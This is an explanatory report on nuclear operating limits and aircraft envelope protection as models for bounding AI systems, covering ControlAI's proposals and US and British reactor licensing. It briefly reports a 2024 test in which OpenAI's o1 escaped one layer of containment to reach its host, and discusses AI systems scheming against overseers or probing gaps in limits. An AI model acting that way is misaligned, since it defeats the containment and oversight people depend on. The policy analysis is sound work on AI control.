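# Nuclear operating limits and aircraft envelope protection as models for bounding AI systems

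## What an operating envelope is, and why some want one required for AI

An operating envelope is the range of conditions in which engineers have shown a system to be safe and in which its operators may run it. Nuclear power plants and modern airliners each have one. Since 2024, the campaign group ControlAI has argued for a similar legal requirement for AI. Before running a system, developers would have to show what it cannot or will not do.

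A passenger lift is a familiar example. A plate in the car states the maximum load, say eight people or 630 kilograms. The manufacturer calculated that limit from what the ropes, brake and motor can bear, with a safety margin, and engineers then tested the lift with weights. A sensor weighs the passengers, and if they are too heavy, the doors stay open until somebody gets out. If an inspector finds the brake worn, the owner has to take the lift out of service, however light the load.

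Most operating envelopes cover several quantities at once, and the limit on one often depends on another. The word "envelope" comes from aviation, where engineers plot quantities such as speed and altitude against each other and draw a boundary around the combinations an aircraft can safely fly. An aircraft's lowest safe speed, for example, depends on its weight, because a heavier aircraft stalls at a higher speed. The boundary marks the limit of what has been shown to be safe, and an aircraft may still be sound beyond it.

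### Two precedents of different kinds

In the United States, a nuclear plant's envelope is part of its operating licence. The Atomic Energy Commission, then the regulator, adopted the governing rule in December 1968. The rule requires a company that wants to run a reactor to propose technical specifications, which set the plant's operating limits and the actions its operators must take when the plant falls outside them. Other countries call these specifications operational limits and conditions. Once the regulator approves them, they bind the company, and violating them breaches the licence even if no harm results.

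Aviation offers a precedent for building limits into hardware and software. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's controls send electrical signals to computers, which calculate how far to move each surface that steers the aircraft. Most of these surfaces have no mechanical link to the controls, so designers can use the computers to limit how the aircraft responds to the pilot. On the Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, a pilot who pulls the stick all the way back in normal conditions gets as much lift as the wing can safely give, and the computers keep the aircraft from stalling. Engineers call such functions envelope protection, and airliners have had them since the A320.

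Nuclear technical specifications legally bind an organisation, while aircraft envelope protection is a machine function that limits what a pilot can do. A legal limit can cover matters that no computer controls, such as how often staff test a pump, but it depends on people obeying it. Flight computers act within a fraction of a second whether or not the pilot agrees, but they can limit only what the aircraft's sensors measure, and only as well as the sensors measure it. Each industry uses both kinds of limit, since reactors also have automatic shutdown systems and pilots also have legal limits in the flight manual. So anyone who says that AI should have "limits like a nuclear plant" or "limits like an airliner" needs to specify whether they mean a duty on the developer or a mechanism around the model.

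### The argument for bounded AI

ControlAI is a non-profit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans across general tasks. Its 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*, starts with measures meant to keep anyone from building such a system for twenty years. *Note 1* (2024), a short critique of the plan, lists the four safety conditions these measures serve: no AIs improving AIs, no AIs capable of breaking out of their environment, no unbounded AIs, and a cap on general intelligence that keeps AI below superhuman level at general tasks.

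The third condition borrows from engineering. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's director and the plan's lead author, explained it in a podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. Miotti argued that before anyone builds a nuclear plant, an aircraft or a bridge, the designers write down their assumptions and calculate how it could fail, how much pressure or traffic it can take, and what margin remains. AI developers work in the opposite order. They make a modern language model by running an optimisation process that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the training data, rather than writing its code line by line. ControlAI calls the results "found systems". The developers do not know what the model can do until training ends, and they may still be discovering new abilities a year after testing it. Miotti said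 that bridges built this way would not stand.

Developers do make predictions using scaling laws, which are observed relationships between a model's performance and the computing power and data used to train it. Miotti granted that these laws are useful. Developers can use them to predict that ten times the computing power will give a stronger model, but not at what size the model will write code as well as a given human programmer or become good at persuading people. Miotti attributed this to the lack of a science for measuring intelligence, and compared intelligence today with temperature before anyone had a scale for it.

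The contrast with aircraft holds but is slightly overstated, because aircraft builders also discover some things late. Test pilots take a prototype towards the edges of its calculated envelope in cautious steps because the calculations may be wrong. But because the test team has those calculations, it knows to stop and find out why when a wing bends further than predicted. A developer who finds an unexpected ability in a released model usually had no prediction to compare it with.

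Miotti considered some AI systems bounded and gave two examples in the interview. The first is a convolutional neural network, a common design for image recognition, that looks for signs of cancer in medical scans. It has learned only from such images, it can output only text, and its developer has not connected it to anything that runs code. The developer can therefore be fairly confident that it will not hack other computers or improve itself. The second is AlphaFold, the protein-structure system from Google DeepMind, which is better than any human at its task but is bounded because it produces only protein structures. Miotti claimed high confidence in this bound, though not certainty, provided that no one attaches tools that could do more with the output. The bound does not limit what a biologist then does with a protein structure.

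The interviewer, Gus Docker, suggested that "unbounded" might just mean "general". Miotti disagreed. He said that general systems could be bounded in principle, except perhaps a full superintelligence, but that nobody had yet done it. A developer would not have to predict everything a general model might do, only show that it lacked particular dangerous or illegal capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or passing on classified information about nuclear weapons. The developer would choose how to show this. It might be possible to inspect the model's internal workings, or to guarantee that the training data contained no chemistry and that the model had not worked the subject out from the rest. People dispute whether anyone can specify such a bound for a general model, let alone prove it. A bounded AI, then, is a system whose possible effects someone can limit in advance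 by a justified argument. It does not have to be narrow, though every example Miotti could point to was.

People outside ControlAI have reached similar ideas by other routes. *Bounded AI might be viable* is pessimistic about giving AI systems the right goals, so it proposes limiting their capabilities along several dimensions at once, with limits that hold even if a system is scheming against its overseers. These limits form an envelope in the aviation sense, except that an AI system might look for gaps in them, which an aircraft does not do. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, drew on the safety engineering of critical systems such as aircraft flight control to examine how AI companies' safety frameworks might work. Even *Note 1*, which proposes dropping the ban on AIs improving AIs, arguing that nobody could draw a workable line between major and minor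 help, counts "no unbounded AIs" among the reasonable conditions.

### How the condition has changed

ControlAI has restated its condition several times, with changes in wording. David Wood's outline of the plan in *Preventing unsafe superintelligence* (2024) gives the corresponding policy as allowing the deployment only of AI systems "with a valid safety justification". ControlAI's *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025), which the group sent to the White House's science office that March, extends the condition to development, stating that nobody should develop or deploy an AI system unless they can make "a robust safety case" about its capabilities of concern. An undated British brief, ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, has nearly the same sentence. Both documents also propose creating a regulator and requiring a licence to train any model with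 more than 10^25 computing operations, but the condition on unbounded AI would apply to smaller models too.

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into four components: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the case holds. The scope is the component closest to an operating envelope. For example, a safety case for a model that answers questions in a chat window may not hold once the model can also control a bank account.

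The change from "bounded" to "safety case" makes the condition easier to apply, and possibly weaker. A safety case required before development must rely on predictions, because there is no model to test yet, and Miotti says the field cannot make such predictions. If the case is required only before deployment, it can rely on tests of the finished model. *Safety cases for frontier AI* describes such a case for current systems, in which the developer tests for dangerous capabilities, without first calculating what the system can do, and argues that it is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

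The wording also shifts from what a system can do to what it will do. In a version of the brief written for any country, ControlAI explains safety cases as robust arguments for why the AI "won't use the capabilities of concern". The policy list in ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* similarly requires companies to demonstrate, before they run an AI, that it will not use forbidden capabilities. The cancer classifier meets this test because it has no such capabilities. A general model might be able to write malicious software but refuse because its developer trained it to. That model could also pass under the later wording if the argument that it will refuse were strong enough. But showing that a model will refuse takes different evidence from showing that it lacks the ability, and people trying to get past its refusals will look for cases the developer's tests missed.

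The most recent text, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, drops the condition. This 2026 draft for the British Parliament has no clause on unbounded AI and does not require a safety case. It would make developing superintelligence a crime. It would also require the home secretary to prescribe precautions against material improvement in four "precursor skills": attacking computer systems, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing high-risk technology such as chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Developers would have to filter their training data, avoid rewarding these skills during training, and look out for related abilities that might transfer. They would not have to prove anything about the finished model. Instead, the home secretary would have to set out for Parliament the threats that the precautions address and the evidence that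 they are adequate, with a review at least every six months.

The draft bill's definition of an AI system covers any system that can adapt its behaviour "in ways not fully specified in advance by its developers". The bill uses that unpredictability only to define which systems the law applies to, whereas Miotti, in the interview, treated it as a defect for developers to fix before deployment.

The regulatory news service MLex (2026) reported that Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, was due to present the bill on 8 September, and Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* confirms that he introduced it. It is a private member's bill without government backing, and such bills very rarely become law. ControlAI demands in its briefs and policy list that developers demonstrate a bound, but its draft for Parliament does not include this requirement.

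### Four tasks

Anyone who writes an operating envelope, whether for a lift or a language model, has to choose the limits, show that the system is safe within them, enforce them while it runs, and act when it goes outside them.

A lift's designer sets limits in kilograms, and a reactor's designer sets them in temperatures and pressures. For AI, ControlAI's briefs name capabilities of concern, which have no agreed unit. Miotti called computing power the best available proxy for intelligence, but an unreliable one. The draft bill avoids the need for a unit by relying on whether an expert would judge a gain in a skill to be meaningful. A safety case must then demonstrate that the system stays within its limits, and it is unclear how much tests can establish without a theory behind them.

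Nuclear licences and flight computers enforce limits differently. ControlAI's proposals mostly follow the licensing model, in which a regulator can withdraw permission, but the limits in Miotti's examples also depend partly on how the system is built. His cancer classifier, for instance, is limited because nobody has connected it to anything that runs code. Such a limit fails if the system can make its own connections. Miotti pointed to 2024 tests in which OpenAI's o1 model was given a broken security exercise, gained access to the machine hosting it, and started a new environment in which to finish. The model got past one layer of containment but did not leave the server. The plan has separate bans on breakout and on AIs improving AIs because either would undo any other limits a developer had set.

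The last task has received the least attention. ControlAI's briefs propose that applicants for a training licence submit shutdown procedures, and that a board have the power to order a dangerous model shut down. Under the draft bill, the home secretary could suspend an activity if they reasonably believed that someone had broken the law, or was likely to, in a way that risked contributing to superintelligence. If a precursor skill was nearing a dangerous level, the home secretary could also give an emergency direction, for up to six months at a time, to a developer who had broken no rule. In each case, an official would decide what to do after a problem had appeared, whereas the operators of a nuclear plant have most of those decisions written down, each with a deadline, before they start the reactor.

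## How a nuclear plant's limits are derived and written into its licence

A nuclear plant's operating limits come from its safety analysis report, in which the company applying for a licence calculates how the plant would behave in a list of accidents. The US rule, 10 CFR 50.36 (eCFR, *§ 50.36 Technical specifications*), requires the technical specifications, which contain the limits, to follow from that report. If an old licence does not designate any technical specifications, the rule treats the whole report as the technical specifications. The applicant must also summarise the reasons for the limits. These summaries, called the bases, are not binding, but operators and inspectors consult them when the meaning of a limit is in doubt.

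### From barriers to limits

The analysis starts with the barriers between the radioactive material and the public. In a water-cooled reactor, the fuel consists of ceramic pellets inside sealed metal tubes, called cladding. Water flows past the tubes in a closed steel circuit called the reactor coolant system, which is surrounded by a containment building. If the cladding fails, radioactive material escapes into the water, and the steel circuit has to hold it.

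The analysts then list the events that could threaten these barriers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes model technical specifications for each main type of plant. In the bases for plants designed by Westinghouse, the NRC (2004) separates events expected at least once in a plant's life from accidents that should never happen but that the plant must still withstand. In an expected event, the fuel must not melt and the coolant pressure must stay below its safety limit. In an accident, some damage is acceptable as long as the radiation dose outside the site stays within a set fraction of the regulatory limit. The fraction depends on how probable the accident is.

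A design-basis accident is one that a plant must be designed and shown to withstand. One example is the sudden break of a large coolant pipe, during which the fuel cladding must stay below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C). Analysts make pessimistic assumptions about the equipment. For instance, they assume that the most effective of the control rods, which drop into the core to stop the nuclear reaction, sticks outside. The remaining rods must still be able to shut the reactor down.

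To calculate how an accident would unfold, analysts have to assume a starting state: the reactor's power, the temperature and pressure of the coolant, and which pumps work. The result holds only if the plant is in that state, or a safer one, when the accident begins, so each important assumption becomes a limit in the licence. The NRC's *General Electric Advanced Technology Manual*, a training text, gives a simple example. If the analysts assumed a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch, the technical specifications will set the same maximum.

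Analysts sometimes have to set a limit by repeated calculation. A reactor core can produce more heat in its top or bottom half, and a large imbalance makes the hottest fuel hotter. In one method that the NRC describes, analysts start with a wide range of allowed imbalance. They calculate the heat patterns that could arise within that range, check whether the fuel would survive the listed accidents starting from each pattern, and adjust the range until it would. The final range goes into the licence. A reactor outside that range may be running normally, but nobody has shown that its fuel would survive a pipe break.

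### What the technical specifications contain

The rule sorts the contents of the technical specifications into categories, six of which apply to an operating reactor.

A safety limit bounds a physical quantity to protect a barrier against radioactive release. Westinghouse plants have safety limits on the coolant pressure, the temperature at the centre of the fuel, and how close the fuel comes to losing contact with liquid water. If the plant exceeds a safety limit, the company must shut the reactor down and may not restart it until the NRC agrees.

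Trip settings ("limiting safety system settings" in the rule) are the values at which automatic protection acts. If a quantity has a safety limit, the company must choose the trip setting so that the protection corrects the problem before the quantity reaches that limit.

A limiting condition for operation (LCO) is the minimum level of performance or working equipment that the plant needs to keep running normally. For example, an LCO might require four working pressure instruments or two working emergency generators. If the plant does not meet an LCO, the operators must shut the reactor down or take another action that the technical specifications allow. Equipment counts as operable if it can perform the safety function that the analysis relies on, whether or not it is in use.

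Surveillance requirements are scheduled tests, calibrations and inspections that show that the plant is meeting its limits and LCOs. For example, staff might compare the readings of duplicate instruments every 12 hours and calibrate the instruments less often.

Design features are physical characteristics that would significantly affect safety if changed and that no other category covers. Examples are the cladding alloy and the spacing of the racks that hold used fuel.

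Finally, administrative controls cover who is in charge, which procedures the plant must have, what records it keeps and what it reports.

### Which items need an LCO

A large plant has many thousands of components, and the rule needs some way to decide which of them matter enough for the licence. Companies originally wrote their technical specifications plant by plant. The NRC training manual recalls that both the contents and people's interpretations of them varied widely. The agency introduced standard versions in the 1970s. In 1993 it adopted a policy statement with criteria for what belonged in them, which it later wrote into the rule, as the page for the NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications* (2021) recounts. An item now needs an LCO if it meets any of four criteria:

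- **Criterion 1** covers instruments that detect, and show in the control room, a significant deterioration of the coolant circuit's pressure boundary. Leak detectors are the usual example.
- **Criterion 2** covers starting conditions in the accident analysis, whether a measured quantity, a design feature or a restriction on operation. The limit on heat imbalance qualifies. So does a limit on sideways tilt, under which no quarter of the core may run more than about 2% above the average.
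- **Criterion 3** covers equipment that the plant mainly relies on to limit a design-basis accident, such as the pumps that inject water after a pipe break.
- **Criterion 4** covers equipment that operating experience or a probabilistic risk assessment has shown to be significant to public safety. General Electric's boiling-water reactors, for example, have a steam-driven pump that can supply the core with water when the reactor is cut off from its turbine. The accident analysis does not count on this pump, but risk assessments show that it matters.

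The criteria also keep some items out of the licence. Every change to the technical specifications needs the regulator's approval, which takes time and money, so companies have reason to move less important items elsewhere. Fire suppression systems used to be in the standard technical specifications, but according to the NRC manual, plants now control them through other procedures that the licence refers to.

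Criteria 2 and 3 depend directly on the list of accidents. If the analysts leave an accident out, its starting conditions and the equipment needed to survive it do not qualify under those criteria. Criterion 4 partly remedies this by allowing evidence from outside the accident analysis.

### A worked example: coolant pressure

In a Westinghouse pressurised-water reactor, high pressure keeps the coolant liquid at temperatures far above water's normal boiling point. Too much pressure could burst the steel circuit. The normal pressure is 2,235 pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure (psig), or about 150 atmospheres.

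The safety limit comes from the strength of the steel. Engineers designed the circuit for 2,500 pounds per square inch (psi) absolute, or 2,485 psig. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers' code allows the pressure in the reactor vessel to rise briefly to 10% above the design value, which is 2,750 psi absolute, or 2,735 psig. The pipes and valves have an allowance of 20%, so the vessel's lower allowance sets the limit.

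The circuit can withstand more than the safety limit of 2,735 psig. Before loading any fuel, the builders fill the components with water and test them at 125% of design pressure, 375 pounds per square inch above that limit.

The table shows what happens on the way up to the limit. Its figures come from the NRC's current model specifications (NUREG-1431), the bases, and another training text, the NRC's *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual*.

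| Pressure (psig) | What happens or applies |
|---|---|
| 2,235 | Normal operation |
| 2,260 to 2,310 | Valves gradually open to spray cooler water into the steam in the pressuriser, the tank that controls the pressure; some of the steam condenses and the pressure falls |
| 2,335 | Relief valves open and let steam out |
| 2,385 | The reactor trips: control rods drop and stop the nuclear reaction |
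| 2,396 | Highest setting at which a trip instrument still counts as operable when staff test it |
| 2,485 | Design pressure |
| 2,735 | Safety limit |

The model specifications print the trip and safety-limit figures in brackets because each plant substitutes its own. For the AP1000, a newer Westinghouse design, the NRC (2014) gives a safety limit of 2,733.5 psig. That is exactly 110% of 2,485 psig, so the small difference seems to come from adding the 10% to the gauge pressure instead of the absolute pressure.

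The trip is set 150 pounds per square inch above normal pressure. This margin allows for ordinary fluctuations and gives the spray and relief valves time to lower the pressure, so the reactor does not shut down at every disturbance.

The next margin is only 11 pounds, from the trip setting of 2,385 to the allowable value of 2,396. It allows for instrument drift. A device set to act at 2,385 may act at 2,390 when staff next test it. They then reset it, and it still counts as having been operable. If it acts above 2,396, it has drifted further than the calculation allowed for, and staff must treat it as inoperable.

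The remaining 339 pounds, up to the safety limit, must cover everything else that could delay the protection. A sensor may read low, especially in the heat and steam of an accident, and the pressure keeps rising while the signal passes through the electronics and the rods fall. The analysts therefore assume that the trip happens at a higher pressure, called the analytical limit, and show that the pressure still stays below the safety limit. They then set the real trip below the analytical limit to allow for instrument errors.

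The analysts do not count on most of the equipment that would help. To size the safety valves, a last set of spring-loaded valves that open if the pressure keeps rising past the trip, they assume that the plant suddenly loses its entire electrical load. The turbine stops drawing steam and heat builds up in the coolant, but the reactor does not trip directly when the turbine does. According to the NRC bases, the analysts also leave out the spray, the relief valves and four other control systems. The plant uses the equipment listed in the table between normal pressure and the trip every day, but the argument that the safety limit will hold does not rely on any of it.

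The trip also has some protection against its own failures. Four instruments measure the pressure, and any two can trip the reactor. The plant needs four because the same instruments feed the ordinary pressure controls. If one fails and reads too low, the controls heat the pressuriser and drive the real pressure up, while the failed instrument will not signal a trip. If a second instrument then fails by chance, the remaining two can still trip the reactor. Operators can turn a knob to change the controls' target pressure, but the knob does not affect the trip, and they cannot block the high-pressure trip.

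### The international and British versions

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gives similar advice to every country with nuclear power. Its 2022 safety guide SSG-70, *Operational Limits and Conditions and Operating Procedures for Nuclear Power Plants*, recommends safety limits, settings for safety systems, limits for normal operation, surveillance, and stated actions for when the plant departs from normal operation. IAEA standards are not generally binding on countries, although many have built them into their own regulations. For restarting a plant that has exceeded a safety limit, the guide recommends an evaluation and approval under the plant's own procedures, which is less strict than the US requirement for the regulator's permission.

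SSG-70 emphasises that operators should be able to measure directly any quantity that has a limit, and to tell clearly whether they have breached the limit. If they cannot measure the quantity, the plant needs a known relationship between it and one they can measure. In the guide's example, operators infer the temperature of the cladding from that of the coolant. An alarm sounds first, then the plant reaches its limit for normal operation, and then automatic protection starts. The cladding keeps heating for a while after that because the safety system takes time to work. Local fuel damage is possible even if the temperature never reaches the safety limit.

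Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) calls the limits operating rules. A condition in every site licence requires the company to produce a safety case that identifies the limits needed to keep the facility within a safe operating envelope. This duty covers every limit that the safety case depends on, whether or not the company has labelled it an operating rule. ONR's *Limits and conditions for nuclear safety (Operating Rules)*, a guide for inspectors that the regulator updated in May 2026, lists tests for a sound rule:

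- It states a limit or condition, and leaves instructions to a separate document.
- Operators can understand it and measure compliance.
- Its wording is clear, without qualifiers such as "approximately".
- It is simple.
- People and equipment can actually do what it requires in the time available.
- One rule covers several related faults where possible, so that there are not too many to follow.
- It allows for measurement errors, so that a plant cannot appear to comply while in fact breaching the limit.

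The guide applies these tests to a glovebox, a sealed cabinet in which workers handle plutonium. Too much plutonium in one place can start a chain reaction, and the safe amount depends on the material's composition, its shape and what surrounds it. A rule covering all these factors would be accurate but hard to follow, so ONR prefers one that allows no more than one container of a given type in the glovebox at any time, which anyone can check by looking.

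The guide also shows how to leave margins when the quantity comes in whole numbers. Suppose analysts can show that four canisters are safe together but cannot show it for five, so the safety limit is four. Equipment or procedures should prevent more than two from being present even after a foreseeable mistake, and the rule for normal work allows one. These three numbers correspond to the safety limit, the trip setting and normal operation in the pressure example, but here the margins come from judgement about what mistakes people might make rather than from calculated instrument drift.

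A British company that complies with every operating rule still has a duty to reduce risks further wherever that is reasonably practicable. ONR also tells its inspectors to challenge rules that exist for commercial reasons or that managers have introduced without support from the safety case. The regulator wants to be able to trace each limit to the analysis behind it.

### Starting from safety criteria: Part 53

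Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) notes that the existing US licensing rules were largely tailored to large reactors cooled by ordinary water. A reactor cooled by molten salt can run near atmospheric pressure, so a pressure limit of 2,735 psig would be meaningless for it. In some designs the fuel is dissolved in the salt, so there is no cladding to protect.

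In 2019 Congress told the NRC to write rules that would suit any reactor technology. The agency finalised them in March 2026, more than a year before the deadline, as Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026) reported. The rules, 10 CFR Part 53, took effect on 29 April. Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors* describes them as optional, so companies can still apply under the older rules.

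Under Part 53, the applicant starts from safety criteria for the whole plant and identifies the functions the plant must perform to meet them, then the equipment that performs those functions, and then the limits within which that equipment can do so. The eCFR's *§ 53.710 Maintaining capabilities and availability of structures, systems, and components* keeps LCOs, surveillance requirements and administrative controls. It requires operating limits for anything that could otherwise stop the plant from performing a necessary safety function, rather than having separate categories called safety limits and trip settings.

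It also requires limits on the amount of radioactive material in the reactor and its supporting systems, where a design-basis accident could release enough of that material to exceed the criteria. These limits restrict how much could escape in any accident, whereas a pressure limit only protects a barrier around the material.

Part 53 makes the method independent of the reactor type, but the method still depends on the accident analysis. LCOs must ensure that the plant meets the criteria in the design-basis accidents the applicant has analysed. More changes may follow, since the NRC issued Part 53 during what K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) calls a "wholesale revision" of its regulations under a presidential order.

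### What the method depends on

The analysts need to know the physics well enough to predict what happens in conditions they have not tested, but they do not need a perfect theory. One of the Westinghouse safety limits concerns the point at which a film of steam covers the fuel and stops the water from cooling it properly. Engineers predict that point with formulas fitted to experiments. The formulas have errors, but engineers have measured how large these tend to be and can choose a margin to allow for them. They divide the heat flow at which the film should form by the actual heat flow, and for two of the formulas the NRC model specifications require this ratio to stay at or above 1.17. This gives at least a 95% probability, at 95% confidence, that even the hottest fuel rod will avoid the film.

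Operating limits also require a small number of quantities that describe the danger. For the core of a Westinghouse plant, a few curves relating power, coolant temperature and pressure can show most of the safe region. Operators can measure all three continuously, and each affects the state of a barrier in a known way. AI developers do not yet have comparable quantities on which to set limits.

A coolant pipe could break in countless places and by countless amounts, so analysts can't calculate every case. They look for the worst case of each kind of accident and show that the plant survives it, which covers the milder ones. This works if they can tell which case is worst. They can for pressure, because they know what heats the coolant and what removes the heat. The approach gives no assurance about kinds of accident they didn't consider, or accidents worse than the ones they chose.

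### Fukushima and events outside the list

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9 earthquake struck off the coast of Japan. The three reactors then running at the Fukushima Daiichi plant shut down automatically. The earthquake cut the plant off from the electricity grid, and the plant's emergency diesel generators started as designed. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the site. The owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had assessed the plant against a tsunami of about 6 metres.

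The water disabled most of the diesel generators and electrical switchboards, and in some units the batteries. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down because the radioactive material in its fuel is still decaying. The operators no longer had the power to remove that heat reliably, and the fuel in all three reactors melted. Hydrogen explosions wrecked several buildings, and more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes.

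Better compliance with operating limits would not have prevented this. A plant with every generator tested and operable that afternoon, and every pressure and temperature in range, could still have lost its power to the flood. The limits were based on the assumption that the sea would stay below a certain height. Spare generators did not help enough because they protect against one machine breaking down by chance, and the flood reached several machines and the switchboards at once. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which one cause defeats protections that were supposed to be independent.

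A 2008 calculation for TEPCO put the possible height of a tsunami at the Fukushima Daiichi site at more than 15 metres, but the company had not rebuilt its defences when the tsunami struck in 2011. People decide which accidents a plant must be designed to survive, and they can decide wrongly when adding one would be expensive and the evidence for it is disputed. A regulator who checks only whether the plant can survive the listed accidents will not notice that one is missing.

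Equipment outside the main accident analysis did help for a time at Fukushima. Unit 2, a boiling-water reactor, had a steam-driven pump of the type that US plants include under criterion 4. The pump supplied the core with water for almost three days before it failed, although for much of that time it lacked the electrical power needed to control it.

Current guidance extends further beyond the design basis. The IAEA guide recommends that operating limits also cover the equipment needed for certain more severe accidents, including portable equipment. ONR expects rules for accidents that get past the main safety systems, where events move slowly enough for people to intervene. A portable generator is useful after a flood, a fire or something nobody predicted, so planners do not have to know the cause in advance. But they cannot show that it will be enough the way they can show that a pressure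 trip will act in time, because that calculation needs a specified accident.

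## What a nuclear operator must do when a condition is not met

Equipment at a nuclear plant breaks often enough that the licence has to provide for it. When a plant does not meet a limiting condition for operation (LCO), the rule in eCFR's *Technical specifications* lets the company follow an agreed remedial action, usually with a deadline, instead of shutting the reactor down. An operator who finds a faulty pump has to decide whether it is operable, find the right table and meet any deadline, but does not have to work out how dangerous the fault is.

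### When an LCO applies

Each LCO states the conditions in which it applies, usually as a list of modes. The NRC's model specifications for Westinghouse plants define six. In mode 1 the reactor runs above 5% of its rated power, and in mode 2 it is starting up at or below 5%. In modes 3, 4 and 5, which differ in coolant temperature, the chain reaction has stopped. The coolant is at least 350°F (177°C) in mode 3 (hot standby), between 350°F and 200°F (93°C) in mode 4 (hot shutdown), and at most 200°F in mode 5 (cold shutdown). In mode 6 (refuelling), staff have loosened at least one of the bolts that hold the lid on the reactor vessel.

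A cooler reactor needs less protection, so a plant that cannot meet an LCO can often move to a higher-numbered mode where the LCO no longer applies. *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #5* (Lochbaum, 2013), a guide for the Union of Concerned Scientists, illustrates this with the accumulators of a Westinghouse plant. These are tanks of water under nitrogen pressure, which pushes the water into the core after a pipe break while the emergency pumps start. The plant needs four accumulators in modes 1 and 2, and in mode 3 while the pressure is above 1,000 pounds per square inch. Below that pressure it needs none. Three tanks hold enough water for the accident, but the plant needs a fourth because the broken pipe may be one that a tank feeds, and that tank's water would spill out through the break.

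### Judging whether equipment is operable

A component counts as operable only if everything it depends on, such as power, cooling water and lubrication, can also perform its function. An otherwise working pump becomes inoperable when its cooling water stops.

Taken literally, this definition means that when a generator fails, everything it would power in an emergency also becomes inoperable, and operators have to follow dozens of tables at once. NRC's *Clarification of the Term "Operable" as It Applies to Single Failure Criterion* (1980), a letter sent to all reactor owners that April, set out an exception. Operators may keep treating such equipment as operable if its normal power supply works and all of its duplicates are operable. They then follow only the generator's deadline.

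The completion time normally starts when a senior licensed operator on the shift determines that the plant does not meet the LCO. If a pump breaks on Sunday but staff do not discover the fault until Tuesday, they have the full completion time from Tuesday to repair it. Starting the time earlier would be impractical because nobody can act on a fault they do not know about, but starting it at discovery makes the scheme depend on people looking for faults and admitting them promptly.

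### Reading the action table

The accumulator table, as Lochbaum described it, is a short one.

| Condition | Required action | Completion time |
|---|---|---|
| One accumulator has the wrong concentration of boron, which absorbs neutrons | Correct it | 72 hours |
| One accumulator is unavailable for any other reason | Restore it | 24 hours |
| The operators miss either deadline | Shut the reactor down, and reduce the pressure below 1,000 pounds per square inch | 6 hours, and 12 hours |
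| Two or more accumulators are unavailable | Shut the reactor down | 7 hours |

Lochbaum pointed out that the deadlines also show how much each item matters to safety. The plant is allowed to run three times as long with the wrong boron concentration as with a closed valve, so the wrong concentration is evidently less serious.

Much of the opening chapter of the model specifications explains how to count the time. When a table allows 6 hours to reach hot standby and 36 hours to reach cold shutdown, both periods start together, so the operators have 36 hours in total, not 42. If they repair the fault during the shutdown, they may stop shutting down and return to normal operation.

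A further failure does not restart the time limit for repairs. Suppose a plant may run for seven days with one of two pumps broken. Pump A fails on Monday, pump B fails on Saturday, and technicians repair pump A a few hours later. The NRC allows the operators only the original seven days plus 24 hours, so they have to repair pump B by Tuesday instead of getting a new seven days from Saturday.

The NRC also found that a plant could meet every repair deadline without ever meeting the LCO. Two systems can fail in turn, each going out of service shortly before technicians restore the other, so at least one is always broken. The model specifications acknowledge that a plant could run like this indefinitely and require the company to limit the total time the LCO goes unmet.

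### The default shutdown

No table can cover every combination of failures. The 1980 letter gave this as the reason most LCOs address only one failed component at a time, and it asked companies to add a general rule, LCO 3.0.3, for everything else. If the plant is in a state the table does not cover, or if the table lists no action for a missed deadline, the operators must shut the reactor down.

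The 1980 version allowed one hour to reach hot standby, six more to reach hot shutdown and another 30 to reach cold shutdown. The current model version gives operators one hour to begin shutting down. Counting that hour, they must reach hot standby within 7 hours, hot shutdown within 13 and cold shutdown within 37. The total is the same, but operators now have longer to bring the reactor down from full power in the first stage.

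Because of LCO 3.0.3, an action table can have gaps without leaving operators free to carry on. Anyone drafting such a table for an AI developer might want to copy this rule. It works for a reactor because engineers know that cold shutdown is safer than full power for nearly every fault.

### One failed diesel generator, hour by hour

A typical US reactor can power its safety equipment from the grid through two separate circuits. It also has two emergency diesel generators, each supplying one of two duplicate sets of equipment, called trains. According to NRC's *AC Sources* (2001), the bases for one type of plant, the accident analysis assumes that the plant loses either all power from the grid or all power from its own generators, and that the worst possible single failure also happens. At least one train must still have power under these conditions.

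With one diesel broken, the plant no longer meets that standard. It can survive the loss of the grid or a fault in the other diesel, but perhaps not both. The 1980 letter described the repair time as a "temporary relaxation of the single failure criterion". The regulator accepts this for a few days because a second failure is unlikely in that time and because a shutdown has its own risks. Shutting down disturbs a plant that was running steadily, and the reactor still needs power for cooling afterwards.

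Suppose a diesel generator fails to start in its monthly test at 10 a.m. on a Monday, and the senior operator declares it inoperable. The table shows the usual deadlines, which vary by plant.

| Deadline | Required action |
|---|---|
| Monday, 11 a.m. | Check that the circuits from the grid are connected and have power, and repeat the check every 8 hours |
| 4 hours after finding a related fault in the other train | Declare the matching equipment on the failed diesel's train inoperable too |
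| Tuesday, 10 a.m. | Determine that the other diesel does not have the same fault, or start it to show that it works |
| Thursday, 10 a.m. | Repair the failed diesel |
| Thursday, 4 p.m., if it is still broken | Reach hot standby |
| Friday, 10 p.m. | Reach cold shutdown |

The four-hour rule covers faults that are harmless alone but not together. Suppose the broken diesel supplies train A while technicians are repairing a cooling pump in train B. If the grid failed, the pump in train A would have no power and the pump in train B would still be under repair. The operators therefore have to count both pumps as inoperable, and the deadline for two pumps is much shorter than the deadline for one diesel.

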